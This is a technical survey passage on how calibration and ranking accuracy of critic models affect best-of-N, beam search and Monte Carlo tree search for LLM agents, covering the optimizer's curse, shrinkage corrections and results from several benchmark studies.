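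Shum and colleagues trained an agent with a critic they describe as poorly calibrated. It scored 15.0% on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 31.3% for the agent trained with SWE-RM alone and 32.5% for the one trained with the combined reward. But the poorly calibrated critic had learned from only 5,000 examples, a twentieth of SWE-RM's data, and it also had a lower AUROC. The experiment therefore shows that a bad critic can ruin training, but not that poor calibration caused the damage.

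## Does a search need calibrated scores, or only a good ranking?

In the SWE-RM experiments, a critic's expected calibration error could more than quadruple while the success rate after best-of-N selection hardly changed, because best-of-N only compares the scores with one another. Other decisions in a search depend on the scores' actual values, so a miscalibrated critic can make the search follow the wrong branch or stop too soon.

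### Decisions that use only the order

Suppose a program replaces every score $r$ with $g(r)$, where $g$ is a strictly increasing function, such as squaring for scores between 0 and 1. The highest score stays the highest:

$$\arg\max_i g(r_i)=\arg\max_i r_i.$$

Squaring a calibrated critic's scores turns 0.7 into 0.49, which ruins their calibration but preserves their order. Park and colleagues point out that best-of-N therefore still returns the same attempt, and that beam search keeps the same partial attempts at each step and so returns the same result. Best-first search also takes states from its queue in the same order.

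The argument applies only to the scores that the program compares. Many systems first combine the scores of individual steps into one score per attempt. If the combined score is the lowest step score or the last one, squaring the step scores doesn't change the ranking of attempts. If it is the average, squaring can change the winner. For example, an attempt with steps scored 0.9 and 0.3 averages 0.6 and loses to an attempt with two steps scored 0.65. After squaring, the first attempt wins with an average of 0.45 against 0.42.

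*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared six ways of combining step scores in best-of-8 on 23 mathematical benchmarks. The last score, the minimum, the average and the product gave accuracies between 72.0% and 72.7%, with no significant differences. The maximum gave 68.8%, and the sum, which grows with the number of steps, gave 67.6%.

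Weighted voting also depends on the scores' values, not only their order. In *KARL* (2026), a study of agents that look up information to answer questions, the search follows the candidate with the highest predicted chance of success at each step, which uses only the order. It repeats this $N$ times and then picks an answer by best-of-N or by a vote weighted by the scores. Suppose three attempts that each score 0.3 give one answer and a single attempt that scores 0.8 gives another. The first answer wins the vote by 0.9 to 0.8. Squaring the scores keeps their order, but the first answer then loses by 0.27 to 0.64.

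A critic can also rank well for a search that compares only the possible next steps, but badly for best-first search, which has to compare states at different depths. Cinquin and colleagues tested both kinds of search with the same process reward model, returning a single solution from each. Always taking the best next step gave 71.6% accuracy, while best-first search, which could jump back to any earlier state with a higher score, gave 46.0%. Best-first search also reached fewer finished solutions than the other methods, as one would expect if early steps tend to score higher than later ones.

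### Decisions that use the numbers

A stopping threshold is the simplest case. Halving every score would make the web agent of Koh and colleagues search for too long, but halving its threshold $\theta$ as well would correct this. Developers can therefore choose a threshold by trial and error without calibrating the critic, as long as a given score means the same thing on later tasks. The software agent of Antoniades and colleagues similarly abandons a branch after several low scores in a row.

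Monte Carlo tree search adds an exploration bonus to each action's average score, so its choice of action depends on how large the scores are relative to the bonus. Suppose a search has tried action A ten times, with an average score of 0.8, and action B five times, with an average of 0.4. With an exploration constant of $c=1$, the bonuses are $\sqrt{(\ln 15)/10}=0.52$ for A and $\sqrt{(\ln 15)/5}=0.74$ for B. The totals are 1.32 for A and 1.14 for B, so the search tries A next. If the critic's scores were half as large, the totals would be 0.92 and 0.94, and it would try B.

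Joppen and Fürnkranz note in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) that the usual exploration constant $c$ suits rewards between 0 and 1. A critic whose scores all lie between 0.6 and 0.7 uses a tenth of that range, so the search will spend much of its budget on branches that the critic ranks low. A smaller $c$ corrects this if the scores are equally compressed on every task. Antoniades and colleagues also add a bonus for states near the root and subtract a penalty for deep ones, and both terms must match the scale of the scores.

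Averaging can change the ranking of branches even without a bonus. Suppose one branch leads to leaves scored 0.5 and 0.5, and another to leaves scored 0.9 and 0.0. The first branch has the higher average, 0.5 compared with 0.45, even though the second contains the highest-scoring leaf.

| | Leaves of branch 1 | Average | Leaves of branch 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.9, 0.0 | 0.45 |
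| Squared scores | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.81, 0.0 | 0.405 |

Squaring the scores keeps the four leaves in the same order but gives the second branch the higher average. If the original scores are true success probabilities and the policy is equally likely to reach either leaf of a branch, the first branch is better, but a critic with squared scores would make the search favor the second.

But if the agent can choose its leaf, the second branch is better because it contains the leaf worth 0.9. Monte Carlo tree search moves towards this answer as it runs, since it visits the better leaf more often and each visit counts in the average. A variant called MIXMAX reaches it sooner by mixing the average with the maximum. With a weight of 0.25 on the maximum, the second branch has a value of $0.25\times0.9+0.75\times0.45=0.56$, against 0.50 for the first.

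The web agent's critic averages its judgments in this way, counting success as 1, "failure, but on the right track" as 0.5, and plain failure as 0. A page with 20 judgments of "on the right track" scores 0.5 and ranks above a page with 8 judgments of success and 12 of plain failure, which scores 0.4. If the middle grade counted as 0.3, the order would be reversed. Koh and colleagues' best-first search uses only the order of the final scores, but that order depends on the value they chose by hand for the middle grade.

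Joppen and Fürnkranz raise the same objection to hand-chosen rewards in video games, where a designer may count a loss as −1 or as −0.5 and get different behaviour. Their search uses only the order of results. It estimates how often a result of one action beats a result of another, instead of averaging each action's results. If action A has led to results of 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and B to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25, A has the higher average (0.4 against 0.3), but B wins two-thirds of the comparisons. This method outperformed ordinary Monte Carlo tree search on a collection of video games, although computing the comparisons took 3 to 20 times as long as averaging.

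If an agent's scores are true success probabilities, though, the search should follow the average rather than the comparison, because A leads to success 40% of the time and B 30%. Discarding the numbers protects a search from a badly scaled critic, but loses useful information when the critic is calibrated.

These cases call for different degrees of accuracy in the numbers:

| Decision | Changes to the scores that leave it unaffected |
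|---|---|
| Best-of-N, beam search, order of a best-first queue | Any strictly increasing transformation |
| Comparing branch averages | Adding a constant; multiplying by a positive constant |
| Branch average plus exploration bonus | Adding a constant; multiplying, if $c$ changes by the same factor |
| Vote weighted by scores | Multiplying by a positive constant |
| Stopping threshold | Any strictly increasing transformation, if $\theta$ changes with it |
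| Number of samples computed from the score | None in general |

A critic that overestimates every state by 0.2 raises every average by 0.2, so the ranking of the averages stays the same, even though the critic's ECE of 0.2 looks poor. Uneven errors, such as large overestimates in the middle of the scale and none at the ends, can change the ranking.

### Setting the number of samples

A system can use the critic's score to decide how many attempts to make. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For this to reach a target $C$, the system needs

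$$(1-p)^N\le 1-C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N\ge\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

The inequality changes direction because $\log(1-p)$ is negative. Park and colleagues use this formula, rounded up and capped, to set the number of attempts in best-of-N and the number of branches in beam search.

Suppose the target is a 99% chance of at least one success. If the critic's score is 0.9, the formula gives $\log 0.01/\log 0.1=2$ samples. But if the true success probability is 0.2, two samples contain a success with probability $1-0.8^2=0.36$, and the system would have needed 21 to reach the target. The opposite mistake, a score of 0.2 when the true probability is 0.9, wastes 19 samples but doesn't lower the chance of success.

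Small errors in $p$ matter most when $p$ is near zero. Changing $p$ from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the number of samples from 2 to 3, while changing it from 0.02 to 0.01 raises it from 228 to 459. ECE gives the first error ten times the weight of the second, so it is a poor guide to how well a critic will set budgets on hard tasks.

Even a calibrated critic can set budgets that are too small. Suppose it gives a score of 0.5 to every state in a group, where half the states have a true success probability of 0.9 and half 0.1. The score is calibrated, and the formula gives a budget of seven samples. Seven samples almost always include a success for the easier states, but the probability is only 0.52 for the harder ones, so the average probability of at least one success is 0.76 instead of 0.99. For this reason, Park and colleagues train their critic to predict a low quantile of the success probability,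 which the true probability will usually exceed, and compute the budget from that.

The formula also assumes that the system will recognise a correct attempt when it has one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a verifier that accepts correct attempts with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, after which the system submits one of the accepted attempts at random. Each attempt is both correct and accepted with probability $a=\tau p$, and accepted at all with probability $s=\tau p+f(1-p)$. On a single task, the chance of submitting a correct attempt is therefore

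$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right].$$

The bracket approaches 1 as $N$ grows, but $a/s$ doesn't depend on $N$. With $p=0.2$, $\tau=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, 21 samples contain a correct attempt 99% of the time, but the system submits a correct one only 69% of the time, and drawing more samples can't raise this above $0.18/0.26=0.692$. To submit a correct attempt 99% of the time, the verifier would have to accept fewer than about one in 440 wrong attempts. A system can use a calibrated estimate of $p$ to decide how many samples to draw, but to benefit from them it still needs to discriminate well among attempts at the same task.

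### How accurate must the ranking be?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested how accurate a critic has to be before tree search beats simpler methods. Their agents wrote database queries to answer plain-language questions (400 from the Spider dataset and 300 from Bird) and short Python programs to solve 500 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The policy was CodeLlama-13B, an open model from 2023. The agents wrote code in several steps but did not act in a changing environment, so the evidence is closer to mathematical reasoning than to web browsing.

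The researchers compared three methods. Re-ranking is best-of-N applied to complete programs. Iterative correction repeatedly revises a program and scores the revisions. Tree search adds one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time, completes the program from each new step, and scores the completed programs. Each new step receives the highest score among its completions, and the search continues from the best partial program. This search uses only the order of the scores because it takes a maximum instead of an average.

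To control accuracy, the researchers built artificial critics with access to the correct answer. Each critic returned the true score $s$ with probability $\tau$ and $1-s$ otherwise. If the true score is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, the correct program scores higher with probability $\tau^2$ and ties with probability $2\tau(1-\tau)$. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of $\tau$.

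When the critic's accuracy $\tau$ was 0.8 or below, tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction on all three datasets. At 0.9 its success rate rose sharply and it began to overtake them. Re-ranking improved steadily with accuracy. On the database tasks, every method needed an accuracy of about 0.8 to beat greedy generation, which takes the policy's most likely program without using a critic. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the critic was perfect.

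Tree search needs better scores partly because it relies on them more often. A search that must choose correctly between two branches five times in a row gets all five right 33% of the time if each choice is 80% accurate, and 59% of the time if each is 90% accurate. Backtracking can repair some mistakes, but Chen and colleagues found that once a wrong partial program had a high score, their search rarely explored anything else.

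It was also 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods, mainly because it had to complete so many programs. With language models as critics, it took 263 to 405 seconds per question on Bird, compared with 16 to 24 seconds for re-ranking.

The researchers then measured real critics by the percentage of pairs in which the correct program had a higher score than the wrong one. The second figure in each cell shows the result after they rejected programs that failed to run and showed the critic what the others returned:

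| Critic | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2 → 83.6 | 49.4 → 79.6 | 62.2 → 70.6 |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 69.7 → 88.5 | 62.1 → 85.1 | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0 → 90.0 | 64.3 → 89.2 | 72.1 → 76.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5 | 76.2 | 93.8 |

The improvement on the database tasks was large because the critics had been making an avoidable mistake. In 25 of 50 pairs that CodeLlama-13B ranked wrongly on Bird, the query it scored higher didn't run.

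With the improved critics, the agents answered more questions correctly, but tree search still didn't clearly beat re-ranking. Greedy generation answered 62.3% of questions correctly on Spider and 16.0% on Bird.

| Critic with execution results | Spider: re-ranking | Spider: tree search | Bird: re-ranking | Bird: tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 65.5% | 62.5% | 21.0% | 22.7% |
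| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 70.3% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 21.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 66.0% | 22.3% | 22.7% |
| Perfect artificial critic | 71.0% | 76.2% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo with execution results was about 90% accurate on both datasets. Artificial critics with that accuracy had given tree search an advantage, but GPT-3.5-Turbo gave it none. One likely reason is that the artificial critics' errors were random, with scores inverted independently of the program. A real critic tends to make the same error on every program of a certain kind, so a search can keep finding programs that the critic overrates.

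Iterative correction on GSM8K gave an extreme example. When asked for a corrected program, CodeLlama-13B often wrote an explanation in English instead. These explanations couldn't run, but they raised the critic's scores because they repeated words from the problem. Accuracy fell to 10.2%, compared with 39.4% for greedy generation. Another possible reason for the gap is that the researchers measured accuracy on a fixed set of programs, while a search keeps producing new ones.

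The 90% threshold for critics is therefore specific to one search design, one weak policy and one kind of error. GPT-4-Turbo exceeded it on GSM8K, but the researchers did not run searches with that model because of its cost. Better scores would not have fixed every failure. With the fine-tuned critic, re-ranking correctly answered 28 Spider questions that tree search did not. In 17 of these, the critic scored a wrong program higher than a correct one. In the other 11, the search ended before it had found a correct program.

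In mathematics, Cinquin and colleagues later found a similar pattern with a specialised critic. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy and a process reward model built for the same model family. Best-of-8 reached 72.7% accuracy, beam search up to 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. Neither search method differed significantly from best-of-8, though both generated many more tokens. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems, so the critic sometimes failed to rank an available correct solution first.

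The critic was also less reliable earlier in a solution, where a tree search needs it most. The correlation between its scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-N can rely on the final scores alone. The paper's version of Monte Carlo tree search also scored only finished solutions, which may be why it had the best average rank of the tree searches.

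### Better critics for a web agent

Koh and colleagues varied the critic in an agent that acted on web pages. They kept GPT-4o as the policy, with a budget of 20 states, and ran the search on 200 VisualWebArena tasks:

| Critic | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgment | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, average of 20 judgments | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 judgments | 32.5% |
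| GPT-4o, average of 20 judgments | 37.0% |
| True reward | 43.5% |

Averaging 20 judgments from the same model instead of using one improved the result by 8.5 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to less noise in the scores. A single judgment can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so many pages tie, but an average of 20 can take 41 values and can separate them.

Averaging also makes the search less likely to stop too early. Suppose the critic has a 10% chance of wrongly judging any unfinished page a success. With one judgment per page, the chance of at least one false success among 20 pages is 88%, and any false success would score 1 and end the search at any threshold up to 1. An average of 20 judgments would rarely come close to 1 through such errors. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better ranking and how much from better stopping.

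The true reward in the last row is 1 on a page that completes the task and 0 everywhere else, so it shows when to stop but not which unfinished page is closer to the goal. A critic that also returned the true success probability of unfinished pages could therefore do better than 43.5%. Even without that guidance, search with the true reward beat search with GPT-4o's scores by 6.5 points, or 13 tasks. Chen and colleagues found that search can fail for lack of such guidance. On 25 Bird questions, tree search with a perfect critic failed where iterative correction succeeded, and in 12 of them it had picked the wrong partial program from several with the same score.

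Unlike the program-writing agents, the web agent did better with tree search than with re-ranking. When the same critic was used to re-rank complete trajectories, the success rate levelled off at about 30% after seven runs. Search reached 32.0% with a budget of five states, which used about as much computation as re-ranking five trajectories. One difference is that the web critic was always given the page an action had led to, whereas critics in the other study judged code from its text alone unless the researchers supplied execution results. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their absolute success rates are mainly of historical interest.

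### When the agent cannot go back

Koh and colleagues' search looked up to five actions ahead, but looking one action ahead with five alternatives raised the success rate from 24.5% to 32.0%, which is 60% of the full search's gain. This is encouraging for agents that can't return to an earlier state.

Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, studied this problem for agents that repair software. They call an environment non-serializable if a program can't save its state at an arbitrary moment and restore it later. Their example is a Docker container, an isolated workspace in which the agent edits files and runs commands. Tools for saving a running container don't reliably preserve shared memory or the links between background processes. Replaying the earlier actions in a new container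 is slow and may not lead to the same state, because some commands depend on timing or on outside systems. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports similar problems for agents that operate desktop software, where snapshots of a virtual machine are slow and take up a lot of storage.

Zainullina and colleagues used two methods that never return to an earlier state. In one-step lookahead, the policy proposes $K$ actions, the critic scores each one, and the agent carries out only the best. In trajectory selection, the agent makes $N$ complete attempts in separate containers, and the program keeps the one whose final action has the highest score. Both methods use only the order of the scores, but in lookahead the critic has to rank actions without seeing their results.

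The critic was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. It learned from 80,000 trajectories by several versions of the policy, with an identifier in the prompt to tell it which version was acting. The policy was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with $K=4$ and $N=10$ for the Qwen policy and $N=5$ for GPT-4o, the success rates were:

| Method | Qwen policy | GPT-4o policy |
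|---|---|---|
| No search | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| One-step lookahead | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Trajectory selection | 37.6% | 34.0% |
| Both | 44.1% | 40.0% |

The gain with GPT-4o is notable because the critic had seen none of its trajectories in training. On all 500 tasks, the Qwen policy reached 40.8% with $K=8$ and $N=15$. This was the best result for an open model at the time, though the SWE-RM agents have since scored far higher.

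The training target also affected the ranking. Zainullina and colleagues multiplied the final reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step between it and the action. With $\gamma=0.9$, an action certain to lead to success 20 steps later has a target of 0.12, while one with a 50% chance of immediate success has a target of 0.5, so the critic would prefer the worse action. With $\gamma=1$, the target is the success probability itself. As $\gamma$ approached 1, the agent's success rate rose and its trajectories grew longer. The researchers read the trajectories and found that the agent was less likely to skip useful steps such as reproducing the bug or running tests. A search may not need calibrated scores to choose an action, but training the critic to estimate the success probability improved its ranking of actions.

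Another way around the problem is to search in a simulation. In the systems that *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reviews, a language model predicts the result of each action, so the search can branch freely without acting in the real environment. One of them, RAP, used a single 33-billion-parameter model to propose actions, predict their results and score them. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, it outperformed GPT-4 reasoning step by step without a search. In a simulated search, however, the critic scores a predicted state, so a wrong prediction can mislead the search even if the critic judges that state correctly.

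### Evidence from stronger models

*DisasterBench* (2026) tested 14 models with five planning methods on tasks that require a correct sequence of tool calls. The strongest models did best with search methods. A Gemini model produced the exact sequence in 73.4% of cases with Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning, and in 72.1% with RAP. GPT-5.4 did best with RAP, at 65.7%. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 28.3% with RAP and Ministral-3B 3.9%, and several of the smaller models did worse with RAP than with a simpler method.

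*DisasterBench* suggests that weak models can't judge unfinished plans reliably, so the search amplifies their mistakes. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that tree search is worthwhile only when the critic is accurate enough, and the strongest models of 2026 may now reach that accuracy on some tasks. But RAP uses one model as both policy and critic, so replacing a weak model with a strong one improves the proposed actions as well as the scores. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that changes the critic and keeps the policy fixed, as Koh and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

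Later work on web agents has concentrated on the search itself. *WebOperator* (2025) compared its method with three earlier tree searches on WebArena, all running on GPT-4o. *Plan-MCTS* (2026) searches over plans instead of single actions and compares the two approaches under the same prompts and budget. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), by contrast, controls the quality of selection on programming problems, using artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. These verifiers judge finished programs, so they are more relevant to best-of-N than to choosing branches in a tree.

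## Why do the branches a critic scores highest disappoint as the search grows?

A critic can be right on average and still overrate the branch that a search picks. Suppose every branch has a 30% chance of success, and the critic scores each one at 0.3 plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. The search picks the branch with the highest score, which usually has a large upward error. The highest score averages 0.45 with 4 branches, 0.56 with 16, and 0.65 with 64, but the chosen branch still succeeds 30% of the time.

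The same figures apply as a tree gets deeper. With four actions per state, there are 4 leaves at depth one, 16 at depth two and 64 at depth three. If the program scores the leaves and passes the best score up at each level, the starting state appears to have a 45% chance of success after one step of lookahead and a 65% chance after three.

This inflation affects a search that stops when a score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the chance that at least one of these branches reaches it by luck is 9% among 4 branches, 31% among 16 and 77% among 64. A threshold that works for a small search will therefore end a large one too early.

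Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which studied choices among alternatives such as investments. Reinforcement learning researchers call it maximization bias. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, by Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), traces it to Thrun and Schwartz's 1993 work on Q-learning, which learns an action's value partly from the highest estimated value in the next state. Mendes and Ritter's web-shopping critic also learns from the best score among a state's successors, so overestimates can enter its training targets.

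Branches normally differ in quality, and then selection does some good. Suppose their true success probabilities vary around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the critic's errors are as before. If both follow a normal distribution, the averages are:

| Branches | Score of the chosen branch | Its true chance of success | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
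| 64 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

A larger search finds better branches, but the highest score rises about three times as fast as the true chance of success. Random error of this kind makes results fall short of the scores, but it doesn't make a larger search worse than a smaller one.

The overestimate is smaller when one option is clearly better than the others, because that option then tends to win on merit. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) shows that the overestimate shrinks more slowly as the spacing grows than they first reported. When the spacing equals the standard deviation of the errors, the best option wins 73% of the time, and the winner's estimate is still too high by 0.54 standard deviations (the original paper gave 0.22). For the same critic and three branches with success probabilities of 0.15, 0.30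 and 0.45, the overestimate is 0.08.

### Unbiased scores and calibrated scores

The critic in these examples is unbiased in the statistical sense. For branches with a given success probability $p$, its errors cancel out, so the average score $r$ equals $p$. Calibration reverses the condition:

$$\text{unbiased: } \mathbb{E}[r\mid p]=p \qquad\qquad \text{calibrated: } \mathbb{E}[p\mid r]=r.$$

Tree search uses a branch's score to estimate its probability of success, so it needs the second property, calibration. In the opening example, where every branch has a 30% chance of success, a calibrated critic would have to score every branch 0.3. The noisy critic is unbiased, but its expected calibration error on these branches is 0.12.

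Choosing the highest-scoring branch doesn't lead to disappointment on average if the critic's scores are calibrated for the population of branches being searched. With calibrated scores, 65% of the branches scored 0.65 succeed. The same is true of those that scored highest in their search, as long as the other branches' scores give no further information about whether they will succeed. The winners' average score then equals their average chance of success, whether the search compared 4 branches or 64.

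The standard way to turn unbiased scores into calibrated ones is to shrink them towards the mean. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on Smith and Winkler's paper, quotes their recommendation to combine each estimate with a prior distribution using Bayes' rule before choosing. If true values vary around a mean $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, the critic's errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, and both are normal, the corrected score is

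$$\hat p = m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(r-m).$$

With $m=0.3$, $\tau=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.15$, the fraction is 0.31, so a score of 0.65 becomes 0.41. If all branches are equally good, $\tau$ is zero and every score becomes 0.3. Applying the formula to the average winning scores in the table gives exactly the true chances beside them.

When $\sigma$ is the same for every branch, shrinkage keeps the branches in the same order. Best-of-N would still return the same attempt, but a stopping threshold or a sampling budget would now use a realistic number. When some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change the choice. Suppose a single judgment by a prompted critic has a standard error of 0.3, so the average of 20 independent judgments has a standard error of 0.067. If one page scores 0.8 on a single judgment and another averages 0.6 over 20 judgments, shrinkage lowers their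 scores to 0.35 and 0.51, and the second page now ranks higher. A critic that estimated its own uncertainty could supply a separate $\sigma$ for each branch.

Other fields use similar corrections, though the two described here were not designed for critics. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) derives estimates and confidence intervals that remain valid for an option chosen because it looked best, such as the most successful policy in a randomised trial. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its shrinkage method reduced bias in evaluations at Meta.

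The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) discusses another option, estimating the winner's value again with independent data. For a prompted critic, this could mean sampling 20 new judgments of the chosen page. The new average wouldn't include the lucky errors that made the page win, but it would repeat any mistake the critic makes consistently about pages of that kind.

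### Calibration across tasks doesn't protect a choice within one task

A critic can have zero expected calibration error over a whole benchmark and still overrate the branches that a search selects. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and every branch has an 80% chance of success on an easy task and a 20% chance on a hard one. The critic scores each branch either high or low, and it gives the high score 80% of the time on easy tasks and 20% of the time on hard ones.

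Across both kinds of task, branches with the high score succeed $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$ of the time, and those with the low score 32%. If the two scores are 0.68 and 0.32, the critic is perfectly calibrated.

If a search has 16 branches on a hard task, the chance that at least one gets the high score of 0.68 is $1-0.8^{16}$, or 97%. The search picks that branch, which succeeds only 20% of the time. On easy tasks the selected branch also scores 0.68, so over all tasks the selected branches have an average score of about 0.68 but succeed half the time.

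The scores of the other branches help show how hard a task is. On a hard task, only about three of the 16 branches get the high score, while on an easy task about 13 do. A correction could use these scores to estimate the average for each task and shrink each branch's score towards that, instead of towards the average over the benchmark. Statisticians call this a hierarchical, or multilevel, model. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did a paper its author published a year later.

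### When a larger search gives worse results

Random errors of equal size can explain why the highest-scored branches disappoint, but not why success sometimes falls as the search grows. One possible cause is that the critic scores some branches more accurately than others. Suppose it scores one branch at its true value of 0.4, while the other branches have a true value of 0.3 and scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. The search picks the better branch 31% of the time when there are 4 others, but only 1% of the time when there are 16, compared with 6% if it chose at random.

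A critic's consistent mistakes can do more damage. Suppose 1% of the policy's attempts fail but contain a feature that always earns the top score. The chance that at least one of these appears, and therefore wins, is 4% among 4 attempts, 15% among 16, 47% among 64 and 92% among 256. Chen and colleagues saw a case like this when English explanations, which couldn't run as programs, raised their critic's scores.

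Researchers call this over-optimization of the critic. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, cited by Dalal and colleagues, found that selecting the best of N outputs with an imperfect reward model improves the true result only up to a certain N and then makes it worse. Dalal and colleagues describe this as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. The critic's average accuracy on ordinary attempts may do little to predict this decline, because a large search selects from the very highest scores. Liu, Xu and colleagues likewise warn in their 2025 survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that accuracy at telling good answers from bad ones may not match performance in best-of-N or search.

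Dalal and colleagues tried to calculate how wide a search can usefully be. Their model has one right candidate among $n$, a quality gap of $\Delta$ between it and the wrong ones, and independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best-scoring wrong candidate gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$ from luck. Setting this equal to $\Delta$ gives a limit of

$$\hat n=1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

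Under this formula, the useful width depends strongly on the critic. If $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, the limit is 2.6 candidates, while a gap of $2.33\sigma$ raises it to 16. But the paper's claim that search becomes harmful beyond this limit doesn't follow from the model. With $\Delta=\sigma$ and 16 candidates, the right candidate scores highest 26% of the time, while a random pick is right 6% of the time. Selection can be worse than a single random sample only if the critic's errors favour wrong candidates in some way.

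The experiments used 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters searched with beam widths from 1 to 4, where a width of $k$ means choosing from $k^2$ candidates at each step. The two scoring methods were perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it, and a trained process reward model from the Math-Shepherd project.

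| Policy | Perplexity: width 1 | Perplexity: width 4 | Process reward model: width 1 | Process reward model: width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

A wider search was worthwhile with the trained critic but not with perplexity. The evidence that widening the search did harm is weaker. The standard error of Llama's 54.3% is 3.4 points, so its drop could be chance, and so could Mistral's. The researchers also didn't measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$, so the results agree with the formula's general direction but don't test its numbers. With the process reward model, all three policies did best at width 4, the largest their budget allowed, although Mistral dipped from 50.8% at width 2 to 47.9% at width 3.

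A small margin between the top two candidates' scores is an easily computed sign that the search may pick the wrong one. In one subject, high-school biology, the margin was below 0.1 in 44% of perplexity-based selections. In one of these, the search dropped a path to the right answer in favor of a wrong one that was ahead by 0.009. A small margin is harmless, though, when both candidates are equally good.

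### Critic-guided search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that guidance from a critic helped small searches but hurt larger ones. For their policies, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on the training problems of GSM8K or the harder MATH dataset. They tested these policies on the GSM8K test set and on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems in five levels of difficulty.

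Both kinds of critic started training from the corresponding policy. The outcome-trained critic learned from the final results of 50 sampled solutions per GSM8K problem or 100 per MATH problem, and the process reward model learned from Math-Shepherd's step labels.

The beam search kept the best $b$ partial solutions at each step and extended each one in eight ways. It produced $b$ complete solutions, which the researchers compared with $b$ independent samples from the same policy. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the $b$.

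With one solution on GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points. Repeated sampling overtook it at 16 solutions or earlier and was about 5 points ahead at 32. On MATH, search guided by the outcome-trained critic was also well ahead with one solution, but repeated sampling overtook it at 4 and led by about 20 points at 32.

Two further settings tested an unfamiliar difficulty level. In one, the researchers trained DeepSeekMath and its critics on MATH levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 and tested them on level 4. In the other, they trained on levels 1 to 4 and tested on level 5. The table shows the coverage of critic-guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath:

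| Test problems | Outcome-trained critic, 1 solution | Outcome-trained critic, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
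| Level 4, held out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, held out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The handicap is larger on harder problems, where search should help most. For the outcome-trained critic, it also grows when the difficulty level is missing from training, by 6.5 points on level 4 and 8.9 on level 5. For the process reward model, it changes by only 2.3 and 1.3 points, which is small for test sets of around 100 problems. The policy hadn't trained on the missing level either, so these settings don't isolate how the critic responds to unfamiliar problems.

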